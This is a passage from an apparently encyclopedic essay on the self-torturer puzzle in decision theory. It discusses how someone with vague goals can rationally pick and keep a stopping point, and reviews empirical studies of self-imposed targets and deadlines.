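The rule depends on which options are available. Andreou says that if every available option is either bad or terrible, a bad one is acceptable. This helps with the case of the man who has foolishly gone on to 600, which was a problem for Tenenbaum and Raffman. He can't get back to any of the great settings, but he can still stop while his situation is bad but not yet terrible.

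### What happens at the edges of a category

The boundaries between categories are blurred, so at 205 it may be unclear whether the self-torturer's situation is great or only good. The word "squarely" excludes such cases, but it is vague too. If 250 is squarely great and 205 is not, there is no obvious first setting in between that qualifies. The rule therefore doesn't produce a range with exact ends, but it does give him a reason to stay away from the edges, and he clearly satisfies it if he stops near 300.

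The number of categories is another problem. Suppose the man also thinks of the settings from about 280 to 320 as superb. His highest category then shrinks from about 200 settings to about 40. If he could keep dividing the top category, he would end up with a single best setting. Andreou needs the man's categories to be coarse enough to prevent this.

Settings 300 and 301 probably belong in the same category, because the self-torturer can't honestly apply a label to one but not the other. In *The real puzzle of the self-torturer* (2015), Andreou mentions Raffman's observation that someone may put two colour patches in different categories when she judges each one alone, yet in the same category when she sees them as a pair. Similarly, the self-torturer might call 190 good and 210 great on separate occasions without being able to find a step between them that takes him from one category to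 the other.

### Can he judge the outcome as a whole?

Tenenbaum (2023), in *Rational Powers in Interaction*, agrees that people sort options into categories, but thinks they do so within a single goal. For instance, a meal at his local taqueria is pretty good, and he has heard that one at a famous restaurant in Copenhagen is superb. His theory doesn't always let people settle for less. If he sets out to buy a pretty good car and finds an excellent one for the same price, he must buy the excellent one, as long as this doesn't interfere with his other goals.

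Tenenbaum is less sure that a combination of money and pain can be great or merely satisfactory as a whole. Once the self-torturer has revised his goals, as Harry had to, he might aim for a significant amount of money and no more than a little pain, and he can stop at a setting that achieves both. Tenenbaum doubts that the strength of the man's desires could make a further judgement about the whole outcome correct, and he asks what else could. He adds that his disagreement with Andreou may be mostly about terminology.

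In many cases, Andreou's and Tenenbaum's views would agree. On either view, a self-torturer who wants to make a significant amount of money can't acceptably stop at setting 0. But suppose he decides to be content with a little money and stops at 20, while still thinking that his life would have been great at 300. Andreou can say that he has settled for too little. Tenenbaum can't easily say this if the man has achieved both of his current goals.

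Andreou's verdict seems better here. People do make judgements of this kind. For example, someone may decide that a job is great all things considered, despite the long commute, without having calculated how many minutes of travel each thousand dollars is worth.

In *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*, Budolfson (2024) suggests that a defender of the standard theory can explain these judgements. If the value of stopping rises to a peak and then falls, as in Elson's model, the settings near the peak are the great ones. Economists reason the same way about pollution, arguing that society should allow it until the harm from one more unit exceeds the benefit. On this account, Andreou's categories are just a rough description of a curve that has a best point.

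She could reply that a person may sort outcomes into categories without having a complete ranking of them. A teacher can tell excellent essays from poor ones without being able to rank the excellent ones. Even a best point wouldn't clearly get rid of the loop. Budolfson himself considers a case like Barry's, in which someone knows that he is at the best setting and can take only one more step. Accepting that step might still seem reasonable, because the extra pain appears insignificant and the money doesn't. Many people will reject the principle behind this because applying it repeatedly leads to agony, but Andreou has a separate rule to prevent that.

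### How would he know that he had gone far enough?

Budolfson also doubts that any of these standards would help the self-torturer much in practice. The man can try out every setting for a while, but he can't learn from this what it is like to live with the pain for years, or to have millions of dollars while he does. At setting 0 he has little idea where the great settings are, and he may reach them without realising it.

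Budolfson advises continuing until one can tell that one has passed the best point, and then stopping. He compares the dial to a game in which someone secretly draws a number between 1 and 1,000. Each day, the player may quit or stay in. A player who stays in on day n receives $10,000 if the number is greater than n and loses $100 otherwise. The sensible strategy is to stay in until the first $100 loss and then quit.

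This works in the game because going too far costs only $100, and the player finds out immediately. The self-torturer may not realise for six months how much the pain is wearing him down. By then, if he has advanced every week, he is 26 settings further on and can't turn the dial back. He would do better to pause, and nothing in Quinn's case prevents him from leaving the dial at 250 for a year and then deciding whether to continue.

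Budolfson thinks his point also counts against Andreou, because she seems to allow the man to stop as soon as he is in the top category, perhaps before he could know it. But Andreou's rule, as stated, rules out only stopping points outside the top category. She can add that it is unwise to stop without good evidence of having reached the top category.

### Why here, and why exactly here?

Whichever standard he uses, the self-torturer will probably have many acceptable settings to choose from. If he stops at 300, he can explain why he didn't stop at 20 or go on to 700, but his only reason for stopping at 300 instead of 301 is that he had to stop somewhere.

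Some philosophers would find an arbitrary choice unsatisfactory. Leibniz held that there can be no choice between absolutely indifferent things, because a choice must have some reason (Ullmann-Margalit 1985). In *Picking and Choosing* (1977), Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser argue that people can rationally pick in such cases. A guest offered a bowl of identical candies has a reason to take one, but can act on it only by taking a particular one. If she refused to take any until she found a reason to favour one, she would go without for no good reason. Stone, in *The Concept of Picking*, likewise concludes that picking and choosing need different kinds of justification, and that each can be as desirable as the other in the right circumstances.

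The same answer works for the friend's question. Stopping at 300 is one way of stopping somewhere in the range, so the self-torturer needs a reason to stop there rather than at 700, but doesn't need one for choosing 300 over 301.

Unlike the guest, he does give something up, since he would have made another $10,000 by going on to 301. But he has to accept a small loss like this to stop at all, and he would lose much more if he went on for the same reason at every setting.

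### Leaving it to chance

MacIntosh thinks that when it is vague where best to stop, a rational person would use a technique to break the symmetry between the candidates. The self-torturer could, for example, pick a number at random from a clearly safe range, such as 250 to 350. If he then goes past that number, MacIntosh would blame ordinary weakness of will, not vagueness.

MacIntosh doesn't intend this for someone whose preferences really run in a loop. According to *The real puzzle of the self-torturer*, MacIntosh thinks such a person should go to the last setting, since at every earlier one he would be worse off staying than moving on. Andreou rejects that reasoning. Someone who accepts her rule could still choose among the great settings by drawing a number, because her rule doesn't determine which one he should take.

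Stone distinguishes a draw from picking. The man has a reason to use the draw, and the draw then selects the setting. It may protect him from his bias. If he waits until he feels like stopping, the weekly offer of money will probably tempt him towards the upper end of the range, whereas the draw is as likely to give him 260 as 340. The draw also gives him a definite number, though whether he has any reason to keep to it is a separate question.

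The draw doesn't remove every arbitrary decision, since he could just as well have used 245 to 355. This does no harm as long as both ends are well inside the acceptable range, and he can make sure they are without knowing exactly where that range begins or ends.

Williams considers randomising as a response to indeterminacy in general, and applies it to the forced march, a version of the sorites. Someone removes grains from a heap one at a time, and after each removal a speaker has to say whether what remains is a heap. She must change her answer somewhere, but there seems to be no particular point at which she should.

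### Series that never end

People can face the same difficulty when nothing is vague. The philosopher John Pollock imagined an immortal person who owns a bottle of wine that keeps improving forever. Whichever day she opens it, a later day would have been better. But if she always waits, she never drinks it, so she has to open it on some day.

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, discuss a case that is closer to the self-torturer's, known as Satan's apple. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve. If she takes only finitely many, she may stay in the Garden of Eden, but if she takes infinitely many, God will expel her. Above all she wants to stay, and after that she wants as much apple as possible. Whatever she does about the other pieces, taking one more gives her more apple and can't turn a finite number of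 pieces into an infinite one. So she seems to have a conclusive reason to take each piece. If she follows this reasoning every time, she takes them all and has to leave. (She could get through infinitely many decisions in a minute by making the first in half a minute, the second in a quarter, and so on.)

No single piece of the apple gets Eve expelled, but there is a sharp difference between eating finitely many pieces and eating infinitely many. Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014), in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, observe that her situation is much like that of someone with intransitive preferences. They argue that people in such cases can be money-pumped even though nothing is obviously wrong with what they want.

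If Eve can commit herself in advance, she should pick some large finite number of pieces to take. Suppose the first piece is half the apple, the second a quarter, and so on. Ten pieces then give her more than 99.9% of it. Eleven would be slightly better, but that is no reason to think ten is a mistake, because one more piece would be slightly better whatever number she picked.

Arntzenius and his co-authors think it is no objection to a decision rule that it leads people to disaster only when they can't commit themselves. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, disagrees and argues that their claim has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory. But a person who can commit herself must still pick a number, and both sides can accept that no number is best.

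Andreou limits her rule to cases with a finite number of categories. If "superb" is the highest category for the wine, the owner should wait until the wine is squarely superb and then drink it on any day she likes. If there is always a higher category, she can't use the rule to decide when to drink it.

So vagueness isn't what makes an arbitrary stopping point reasonable, but it matters because real series are finite. In a finite series, someone with a complete and transitive ranking always has at least one option that nothing outranks, so she needn't settle for less. The self-torturer has only 1,001 settings, so he can lack such an option only if his preferences run in a loop or leave some comparisons unsettled. Vague goals are one explanation of how a sensible person could have such preferences. They may not be the only one, since Andreou notes that the philosopher Larry Temkin has argued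 forcefully that rational preferences could run in a loop without vagueness.

Vagueness also makes stopping harder to get right. Eve can't stop too late, because she can stay in the garden even if she stops after a billion pieces. The self-torturer can stop at 900 and still have ruined his life. He has to stop within a range whose edges he can't locate, so he has good reason to leave a margin for error, which Eve doesn't need.

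### Ages and speed limits

Lawmakers often have to put an exact number on something vague. Young people gradually become mature enough to vote, and driving gradually becomes dangerous as speed increases, but the law may set a voting age of 18 and a speed limit of 30 miles an hour. There is no good reason to think that driving at 30 is safe and driving at 31 is not.

The usual defence is that the law needs a line somewhere. If it told people only to drive at a reasonable speed, drivers would disagree about what that meant, and the police could treat similar drivers differently. A speed limit of 5 would make cars almost useless in town, while a limit of 90 would protect nobody. These considerations support a range of limits, and lawmakers may pick any number within it, perhaps a round one because people will remember it.

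Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes made this argument in his 1928 dissent in the US Supreme Court case *Louisville Gas & Electric Co. v. Coleman*. He conceded that such a line looks arbitrary if one ignores the need for it, and that a line slightly to either side might be nearly as good. But since there must be a line and there is no logical way to fix its exact place, he thought courts should accept the legislature's decision unless it is far from any reasonable one.

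This is not much comfort to someone who just misses the cutoff. A girl who turns 18 a week after an election can't vote, although a boy in her class who is two weeks older can. She may know more about politics than he does, and nobody thinks that two weeks made him mature. She can reasonably complain that the law treats them differently when there is no relevant difference between them.

Lawmakers could move the voting age so that she qualifies, but then someone slightly younger would have the same complaint. They could instead have officials judge each young person's maturity, but the officials would make mistakes, and some would use their discretion to keep their opponents from voting. The officials would also have to decide borderline cases, so some people would still narrowly fail. The girl is right that the line doesn't reflect a difference between her and her classmate, but that doesn't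 mean the law wrongs her if any workable alternative would do the same or worse to somebody else.

This reply is convincing for voting, partly because she will be able to vote next time. It is weaker when a great deal depends on a small difference and the law could easily reduce what is at stake. Suppose a family loses a $5,000 benefit as soon as its income exceeds $30,000 by one dollar. The government needs some limit on who receives the benefit, but it could instead withdraw 50 cents of the benefit for each dollar above $30,000, so that the payments end at $40,000. These figures would still be somewhat arbitrary, but no family would lose thousands of dollars by earning one dollar more.

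The self-torturer needs an exact number less than lawmakers do. Lawmakers have to tell many people in advance what is allowed, and pedestrians rely on drivers knowing the speed limit. Nobody else relies on the self-torturer to stop at 300, and he can satisfy his goals without naming a number. He has reason to name one mainly if he doubts that he would otherwise stop in time.

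## Once a stopping point is picked, is there a reason to keep to it?

Suppose the self-torturer decides at the start to stop at 300. Nearly six years later he gets there and feels the way he expected to feel. He takes one more payment that week, then stays at 301 for the rest of his life. Tenenbaum and Raffman discuss a similar case, in which a man plans to stop at 25 but stops at 26, and they find nothing irrational in it. He has more money than he planned to have and feels no more pain than he would have at 25. They ask how going to 26 could have been a mistake if 26 is an acceptable place to stop.

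Someone might answer that he was lucky, because he dropped his plan with nothing to replace it and happened to stop one step later. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that he controls the dial and knows what it does, so it is hard to see how luck is involved. They take the same view of MacIntosh's random draw. If the draw gives 287 and the man stops at 288, he has ignored a number, but it isn't clear why that should matter. On their account, he doesn't have to make a plan, and he may reconsider any plan he makes. They allow that a plan could be prudent for someone who would rather not deliberate every week.

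Quinn would disagree, because he thought a person must keep to a reasonable plan unless something unforeseen comes up, and at 300 nothing has. White says the question about 25 and 26 doesn't refute people who rely on plans, but it does show what they have to explain. His own rule avoids the question because it lets the man go to 301 if he could reasonably have planned to stop there, even if he actually planned to stop at 300.

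### The same problem again

If he may change his mind at 300, he may also change it at 301, because he has no better reason for settling on 301 than he had for settling on 300, and the next offer is just as good. Each change earns him $10,000 and does him no harm he can feel. But if he changes his mind every week, he will reach 1,000 despite always having a plan to stop.

So reopening a stopping point raises the same difficulty as turning the dial, because doing it once does no harm but doing it endlessly ruins him. Keeping to the point he has picked is a general means to a life fairly free of pain, since he has to do it eventually but not in any particular week.

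Tenenbaum and Raffman could accept this without much trouble, because the requirement to stop somewhere already covers it. A man who picks 300 as his stopping point, then 301, then 302, is doing what a man with no plan does, except that he keeps announcing where he will stop. But this shows how little the pick contributes on their account. The pick is more like a forecast than a decision, and if it turns out to be wrong, he can make another.

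Other people can reopen the matter too. Suppose the doctor who runs the device phones him every week. She correctly points out that he had no reason to pick 300 over 301, that 301 would serve his goals equally well, and that moving to 301 would make him $10,000 richer. Does he have an answer?

### What would make a stopping point stable?

He has an answer, but its strength depends on what "stable" means. A stopping point could be stable because there is no reason to leave it. Someone who has found the cheapest petrol in town, for example, has no reason to drive on to the next station. The peak in Elson's precise model is stable in this sense, because the extra pain of the next step outweighs the extra money. On the vague-goal account, no setting below the last is stable in this sense, because at each one the man prefers the next.

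A stopping point could also be stable because leaving it would be irrational, even though there is some reason to leave. Promises work roughly like this. If a woman has promised to help a friend move on Saturday and then receives a better invitation, she has some reason to accept it, but she still ought to help her friend. The self-torturer hasn't promised to stop at 300, and Tenenbaum and Raffman think he may go on to 301 as long as it is well inside the acceptable range. Near the upper edge he has fewer chances left to stop, but even there they don't identify a step he must refuse.

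The vague-goal account provides the weakest kind of stability, in which nobody can show that staying is irrational. When the doctor says that 301 is better, the man can agree, but reply that he has to turn down a better setting at some point and may as well do it now. If she asks what is special about 300, he can admit that nothing is. He can give the same answer every time she calls, and it will be just as good.

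A parent who has set bedtime at eight doesn't need to show that eight is better than five past. The child has to go to bed sometime, and the argument for five more minutes would work again at five past. Without this reply, a parent may feel foolish for insisting on eight.

But the self-torturer can defend accepting the doctor's offer just as easily, because 301 is still an acceptable place to stop. He could keep defending each new decision equally well until he was clearly in too much pain. On this account, he can answer arguments for leaving his stopping point, but he has no reason to stay there if he feels like moving on.

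### Would he regret moving on?

Perhaps he should refuse because of what would happen later if he accepted. The philosopher Michael Bratman argues this using what he calls a no-regret condition. As Tenenbaum and Raffman describe it, a person may rationally keep to a plan she would now prefer to abandon if she reasonably expects to regret abandoning it and not to regret keeping it. Bratman thinks the self-torturer at 300 may reasonably expect to slide all the way to 1,000 if he goes on. His decision to stop at 300 was his best chance of stopping, Bratman argues, and if he doesn't keep to it he has little reason to think he will keep to a later one. Tenenbaum and Raffman agree that he should stay at 300 if the only alternative is 1,000, but they see no reason why a rational person should believe that it is. He knows that 1,000 is unacceptable and that he can stop before then, so he can expect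 to stop somewhere sensible, with or without a new plan. Some people's psychology may let them stop only where they planned to, but this isn't true of rational people in general.

The reply is convincing for a man who has no history of breaking his plans, but less so for one who picked 300, then 305, then 320, and is now at 340. He has good evidence that he doesn't stop where he says he will, so Bratman's gloomy forecast may be right about him. Oddly, this means the least reliable people have the most reason to keep to the point they picked, since a reliable man can go to 301 and trust himself to stop there.

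Tenenbaum's advice to people who expect to fail was to treat their own habits as part of their circumstances and adopt a stricter policy. In the *Philosophical Inquiries* symposium he adds that this isn't an exception to his theory, because a man who expects to act irrationally without a stricter policy isn't taking sufficient means to his goal until he adopts one. But the man at 340 can reopen a policy as easily as he reopened his plans. If he has broken three resolutions to stop, he needs some reason to think the fourth will be different.

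In 1996 the economist Narayana Kocherlakota proposed a test that helps explain why threats against oneself often fail. Suppose a woman keeps to a diet by telling herself that if she cheats once, she will give it up for good. If she does cheat, she will probably see that she would be better off starting the diet again the next morning. If she can foresee this, the threat won't deter her. Kocherlakota called a plan reconsideration-proof if, roughly, it doesn't depend on a threat that the person would want to drop when the time came to carry it out.

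His model concerns people who face the same kind of choice forever and whose preferences change over time, so it doesn't apply directly to the dial. But Bratman's argument has a similar weakness. The self-torturer may tell himself at 300 that if he takes one more step, he will go all the way. At 301 he would have no reason to carry out the threat, because he could stop there and have nearly everything he wanted. The threat works only if he really couldn't stop himself.

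### Does picking create a reason?

A more direct suggestion is that picking 300 changes what the man has reason to do. Before he picked it, he had no more reason to stop there than at 301, but perhaps having decided on 300 gives him some reason to stop there.

If deciding to do something always gave a person a reason to do it, the self-torturer could give himself a reason to go to 900 by deciding to go there, which seems too easy a way to get one. The philosopher John Broome denies that intentions are reasons. On his view, someone who intends to do a thing must either do it or give up the intention. So the self-torturer would be irrational if he went to 301 while still intending to stop at 300. But he can meet this requirement by changing his mind first, which is what happens when he reopens the question.

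Ruth Chang, who is more sympathetic to the idea, argues that people can create reasons by an act of will when their existing reasons don't settle what to do. If a woman who could equally well become a lawyer or a pianist commits herself to music, Chang thinks she gains a new reason to pursue it. But Chang distinguishes committing oneself to an option from merely picking it, so taking a candy from a bowl or drawing a number between 250 and 350 wouldn't create this kind of reason.

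Even if the self-torturer commits himself to 300, it is unclear whether Chang's condition holds. His reasons don't favour either 300 or 301 when he compares them as places to stop in a long series, but they favour 301 by $10,000 when he compares the two by themselves. He can say that only the first comparison matters, but the doctor on the phone will keep asking him about the second.

The strength of the new reason is also a problem. A weak reason could settle a choice between two identical candies, but it wouldn't outweigh $10,000. A reason strong enough to do that would make it hard to correct a bad pick. If the man was nervous at the start and committed himself to 120, but on reaching it finds the pain much easier to live with than he had feared, he should surely feel free to go on. One could say that his commitment binds him only if it was sensible and nothing has surprised him, but that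 is close to Quinn's view of plans, and it doesn't answer Tenenbaum and Raffman's question.

White has a simpler explanation of why plans seem to matter. He thinks the man at 300 should be guided by the comparisons of distant settings that went into the plan, not by the fact that he made a decision. This explains why he shouldn't ignore what he worked out at the start just because someone offers him $10,000, but not why he should stop at 300 instead of 301, since the comparisons gave him no reason to prefer one to the other.

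There are also ordinary reasons to leave a settled question alone. The man may sleep badly whenever he reopens it, or he may have told his family that the business is finished. But each reopening earns him $10,000, and most people would put up with one bad night for that. If he reopens the question every week until the dial runs out, he will have 700 bad nights over more than thirteen years, which might well not be worth the money even leaving aside the pain. So the lost sleep gives him a reason to stop reopening the question at some point, but again not in any particular week.

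### Larry's $200

In Tenenbaum's example, Larry loses money by changing his mind. He buys a ball and net for $200 to become a professional footballer, then decides to be a stay-at-home father instead. For that he needs an instructional DVD, which also costs $200. Once he buys it, he will have spent $400 to start a life that he could have started for $200.

Bratman calls this kind of switching "brute shuffling". Tenenbaum grants that Larry's two choices look foolish together, but he doesn't think Larry is irrational. An extra $200 wouldn't have made either life the better one, so Larry could permissibly have stayed at home even if that had cost $400 from the beginning.

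Andreou asks why Tenenbaum would criticise Larry only for changing his mind so often that he ran short of money. She thinks that if several changes of mind took Larry's finances from good to merely satisfactory, something would already have gone wrong, even though he wasn't short of money. If that is a mistake, she sees no good reason to excuse the first $200, since she thinks people are answerable for how their choices add up over time. In his symposium reply, Tenenbaum addresses her other criticisms but not this one.

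Andreou seems right that Larry has made a mistake, but this doesn't show that buying the ball gave him a reason to play football. When he changes his mind, football will cost him nothing more and staying at home will cost $200, so he has a small financial reason to keep to his first choice. That reason comes from the price of the DVD. If the shop had offered a full refund, or if he had waited ten minutes before buying anything, there would have been nothing to criticise.

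Larry's case gives the self-torturer no reason to stay at 300 on the dial, because the self-torturer gets paid for changing his mind. Andreou doesn't claim otherwise. Her criticism of Larry depends on the fact that he had an option that nothing outranked, and the self-torturer has no such option.

The self-torturer could still waste money as Larry did. Suppose he reaches 300 and pays $15,000 for a lock on the dial. A week later he pays a locksmith $2,000 to remove it, and advances to 301 for $10,000. He now has $2,993,000. If he had never bought the lock, he would be at the same setting with $3,010,000. Removing the lock and advancing made him $8,000 richer than leaving it on, and buying it may have seemed wise at the time, but the two decisions together cost him $17,000. He should have either kept the lock or never bought it.

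### What if he can predict his own choices?

The argument between Bratman and his critics depends on what the self-torturer would do after 301. Suppose he can work this out exactly. He knows that at every setting he will compare stopping there with where he would end up if he went on, and choose whichever he prefers. Decision theorists call this sophisticated choice. For simplicity, suppose also that the offers end for good the first time he refuses one.

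He has to begin at the top. At 999, he prefers to go on to 1,000, because it feels the same and pays more. He also prefers 1,000 to the settings just below 999, which pay less and hurt almost as much. But if a setting is low enough, the relief from pain is worth more to him than the extra money. Suppose that 800 is the highest setting he prefers to 1,000, 560 is the highest he prefers to 800, and 320 is the highest he prefers to 560. He doesn't prefer any lower setting to 320. Whenever he doesn't prefer the lower of two settings, he prefers the higher.

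| Current setting | Where he would end up if he went on | What he does |
|---|---|---|
| 801 to 999 | 1,000 | Goes on |
| 800 | 1,000 | Stops |
| 561 to 799 | 800 | Goes on |
| 560 | 800 | Stops |
| 321 to 559 | 560 | Goes on |
| 320 | 560 | Stops |
| 0 to 319 | 320 | Goes on |

Starting from 0, he advances to 320 and stops. He would like to be at 321, but he predicts that if he went there he would continue to 560, and he prefers 320 to 560. Given that prediction, he has no reason to leave 320. He wouldn't keep to a plan to stop at 300, because at 300 he would know that he could go on to 320 and stop there, which he prefers.

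Carlson's rule can give a different answer. It tells the man to plan to stop at the highest setting he prefers to every lower one. Suppose that is 400. When he gets there, he will predict that going on leads to 560, which by stipulation he prefers to 400. If he always acts on his preferences between two outcomes, he will abandon the plan and go on. White notes that Carlson offers his rule only as a way of choosing a plan and leaves open why the man should keep to the plan.

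The stability of 320 seems to provide what the vague-goal account couldn't, but it depends on some odd things, including where the dial ends. Suppose the dial went up only to 900, and that 690 is the highest setting he prefers to 900, 450 the highest he prefers to 690, and 210 the highest he prefers to 450, with nothing lower preferred to 210. He would then stop at 210. Removing the settings from 901 to 1,000 would therefore cost him $1,100,000, even though they are all agonising and he never intends to go near them. It is hard to believe that where he should stop depends on exactly how much more pain the device could cause.

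The example also needs preferences much sharper than anyone has. The man prefers 320 to 560, and 560 to 321, although he can't feel any difference between 320 and 321. A more realistic man might say only that the highest setting he prefers to 1,000 is between 780 and 820. If his later comparisons are equally imprecise and the errors add up, the next stop is between 520 and 600, and the one after that is between 260 and 380. When he reaches 320, he can't tell whether going on would take him to 560 or only to 340. Reasoning backwards has given him another vague range.

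The assumption that a refusal ends the offers matters even more. Quinn lets the man refuse one week and advance the next. Suppose the experimenters have also announced that they will make exactly 1,000 weekly offers. Like Barry's injection, the last offer has no others after it, so he will take it. The week before, he knows that he will take the last one whatever he does now. He can therefore finish either one or two steps above his current setting, and he prefers two. The same reasoning applies in every earlier week, so he takes all the offers and ends up at 1,000. If the offers have no announced end, this argument has no last offer to start from, and stopping at 320 may still be stable.

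Tenenbaum and Raffman can reject this way of reasoning. They credit the philosopher Donald Hubin with pointing out that Non-Segmentation is like denying subgame perfection, a standard principle of game theory, for a one-player game. Subgame perfection requires a strategy to be the best one from any point in the game onward, however the player got there, and the usual way to find such a strategy is to reason backwards. For Tenenbaum and Raffman, the man at 321 doesn't have to choose between 321 and 560 by asking which he prefers, because his goal of a life fairly free of pain permits him to stop. If he knows this at 320, he has no reason to predict that one more step will take him to 560, so 320 loses its special status.

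### Why a round number is harder to leave

A man who doesn't fully trust himself may do better with a stopping point that stands out. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if they couldn't communicate beforehand. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Other stations and times would have worked just as well if both people had chosen them, but each could expect the other to think of Grand Central at noon. Schelling called such solutions focal points.

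He thought they also explain where people stop giving way in negotiations. Two armies may settle on a river as the boundary between them even if it has little military value. If one side retreats a mile behind the river, the other will wonder why that side shouldn't retreat another mile, since one field looks much like the next. At the river, each side can expect the other to hold.

The self-torturer's negotiations with the doctor are similar. If he stops at 317, with $3,170,000, she can ask what is wrong with 318, and they both know she could have asked the same thing a week ago. At 300 he has exactly three million dollars. This doesn't make him any happier than $3,010,000 would, but it makes his refusal easier to believe. If she persuades him to go past 300, they both have reason to expect that she can persuade him to go past 301 too.

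The psychiatrist George Ainslie applies this idea to self-control. He thinks of it as a kind of bargaining between a person's present and future selves, in which each choice affects what she expects to do later. Someone who has resolved to drink moderately can usually persuade herself that tonight's third glass is still moderate. If she has resolved not to drink at all, she can't have one glass without noticing that she has broken her resolution, and she may then expect to break it again. Ainslie calls the boundary between some and none a bright line. People who eat too much have a harder problem, because they can't give up eating.

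This supplies some of what was missing from Bratman's argument. Tenenbaum and Raffman asked why the self-torturer should expect to slide to 1,000 if he leaves the setting he planned to stop at. There may be no good answer if that setting looks like all its neighbours, but if it is the one setting that he and everyone he knows have been treating as the end, leaving it may change what he can expect of himself. He would then have a practical reason to stay at 300, though it depends on his psychology, and a man who could comfortably stop at 301 wouldn't have it.

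If round numbers are easier to keep to, he also has some reason to pick 300 over 317 in the first place. That makes his choice less arbitrary, though it is still arbitrary as far as money and pain are concerned. He also has to make sure that the conspicuous setting he picks is acceptable, since the most conspicuous one on the dial is 0, where he makes no money, and the next is probably 1,000.

There are also many round numbers between 200 and 400. The doctor may suggest 350 as a fair compromise between 300 and 400, or remark that $4,000,000 is rounder than $3,500,000. A drinker who gives up alcohol doesn't face this problem, because there is only one zero. The self-torturer can make 300 stand out more by telling his friends about it or writing it on the dial, though experiments would be needed to show how well this works.

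A bright line can also make a lapse worse. If the man sees 300 as the test of whether he can stop at all, and in a weak moment goes to 301, he may decide that he has failed and give up trying to stop. If he had thought of 300 as one acceptable stopping point among many, he could have accepted the lapse and stopped at 301.

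## Do people and groups keep to limits they set arbitrarily?

Nobody could ethically build Quinn's device, so there is no direct evidence of how many people would stop at 300 after marking it on the dial as their limit. Researchers have instead studied runners with target times, students with deadlines, and groups trying to avoid a shared loss. Most of these people had to make themselves do something tiring or dull, whereas the self-torturer has to turn down something he wants.

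### Do arbitrary numbers affect what people do?

According to prospect theory, a psychological account of choice by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. Losses affect them more than gains of the same size, and each additional dollar matters less the further they are from that point. Heath, Larrick and Wu (1999), in *Goals as reference points*, argue that a goal can serve as the reference point. In one of their hypothetical problems, Sally and Trish usually do 25 sit-ups each. One day they both do the same number, which is higher than usual, above Sally's goal and below Trish's. On this theory, Trish will be more disappointed than Sally is pleased.

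If this is right, picking 300 could make the next payment less tempting. Suppose the self-torturer aims for $3,000,000, and being $10,000 short bothers him twice as much as an extra $10,000 would please him. The step from 299 to 300 is then worth twice as much to him as the step from 300 to 301. But the step to 301 is still worth something, and he can't feel the extra pain, so he would prefer to take it. The target would also make it harder to stop at 250, which is just as acceptable. He might do better to think of 300 as the most pain he will put up with, because going past it would then feel like a loss.

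Marathon runners provide evidence that arbitrary numbers can affect behaviour. In *Reference-Dependent Preferences*, Allen, Dechow and colleagues (2017) examined 9,789,093 finishing times and found that they bunched at round numbers such as four hours, even though a runner who finishes in 3:59 has done hardly any better than one who finishes in 4:01. Runners planned for these times and adjusted their effort near the finish. Allen and colleagues conclude that the bunching isn't due to rewards such as qualifying for the Boston Marathon, to the influence of other runners or to official pacesetters.

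This shows that people will work harder to reach an arbitrary number, but not that they will stop there when they would rather go on. The runner at 3:59 stops because the race is over. The study also covers only round numbers that many runners share, so it doesn't show whether someone would care as much about a target of 3:52, or about a setting of 287 they had drawn at random. *Do males differ from females* (Allen and Dechow, 2019) found that men focus more than women on beating round numbers.

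Taxi drivers are closer to the self-torturer, since they can usually earn more by taking another fare. In 1997 the economist Colin Camerer and colleagues reported that New York drivers tended to work shorter shifts on days when they earned more per hour, as if they went home after reaching a daily target. The economist Henry Farber later studied a much larger set of trips and found that most drivers worked longer on good days. So daily earnings targets probably don't often stop people who could easily make more.

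### Do people keep to deadlines they set themselves?

For more than twenty years, the best-known evidence on this question was a 2002 paper by Ariely and Wertenbroch. In one study, 99 professionals on a course at MIT each wrote three short papers. In another, 60 people proofread three texts over three weeks. The paper reported that many people chose to set themselves deadlines with penalties for lateness, and that these deadlines helped, but less than evenly spaced deadlines set by someone else.

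The journal *Psychological Science* retracted the paper on September 2, 2026 (Retraction Watch, *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted*, 2026). In *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2026) had examined the proofreading data and concluded that it had been severely tampered with or fabricated. Of the 20 people who had only a final deadline, 18 had exactly the same number of corrections on each of the three texts as another person in the group. In *Artificial Deadlines (Part 2)*, they argued that someone had also altered 13 grades in the other study. Wertenbroch, who says he never had access to the data, found their evidence convincing and asked the journal to retract the paper. In *An Update*, Ariely (2026) acknowledged "serious anomalies" and said he didn't have the records to explain them. The paper's results are therefore not evidence either way.

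*Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance"* (Hyndman and Bisin, 2025) repeated the proofreading study with 124 people at an American university. Participants earned 20 cents for each error they found and lost $2 for each day they were late. One group had evenly spaced deadlines, another could set its own, and the third had only a final deadline after three weeks. About nine in ten people who could set their own deadlines did so for each text. On average, they chose dates about 12, 8 and 4 days before the final deadline.

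The deadlines made no significant difference to how many errors people found, how late they were or how much they earned. Only about four in ten participants submitted all three texts, which makes it harder to rule out a small effect, but the large effect in the 2002 paper should have been easy to detect. An earlier run with 120 people, described in a 2024 draft of the replication, had similar results.

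The same two economists had found something similar with a different task. Bisin and Hyndman (2020), in *Present-bias, procrastination and deadlines in a field experiment*, paid 278 students to alphabetize lists of 150 or 200 words. Some had a week to do one list for $20, and others had two weeks to do up to three lists for $15 each. Anyone who missed a deadline lost the payment for that list. Many students set themselves early deadlines when they could, but deadlines didn't lead them to finish more lists. Students often began shortly before the deadline, made mistakes and ran out of time. Those who gave up on one list usually gave up on the rest too.

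Intermediate deadlines may even make people less likely to finish. Hyndman and Bisin describe a 2011 experiment in which Nicholas Burger and colleagues offered students $95 to study for 75 hours in a particular place over five weeks. Some students also had to log about 12 hours in each of the first four weeks. About 40% of these students completed the 75 hours, compared with over 60% of those who could divide up the time as they liked.

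Tenenbaum's theory suggests a reason for this difference. Without the weekly targets, no particular week was essential, and a student who missed one because of exams could make up the hours later. The targets took away some of that freedom, even though students could reach 75 hours without them.

These results don't show that all self-imposed limits are useless. Wertenbroch cites several other studies in which people chose to restrict their own options. In one, Xavier Giné and colleagues offered smokers in the Philippines a contract that took their own money if they didn't quit. Smokers who received the offer were somewhat more likely to have quit six months later. But their limit was zero cigarettes, which is less arbitrary than 300 on the dial, and breaking it cost them money.

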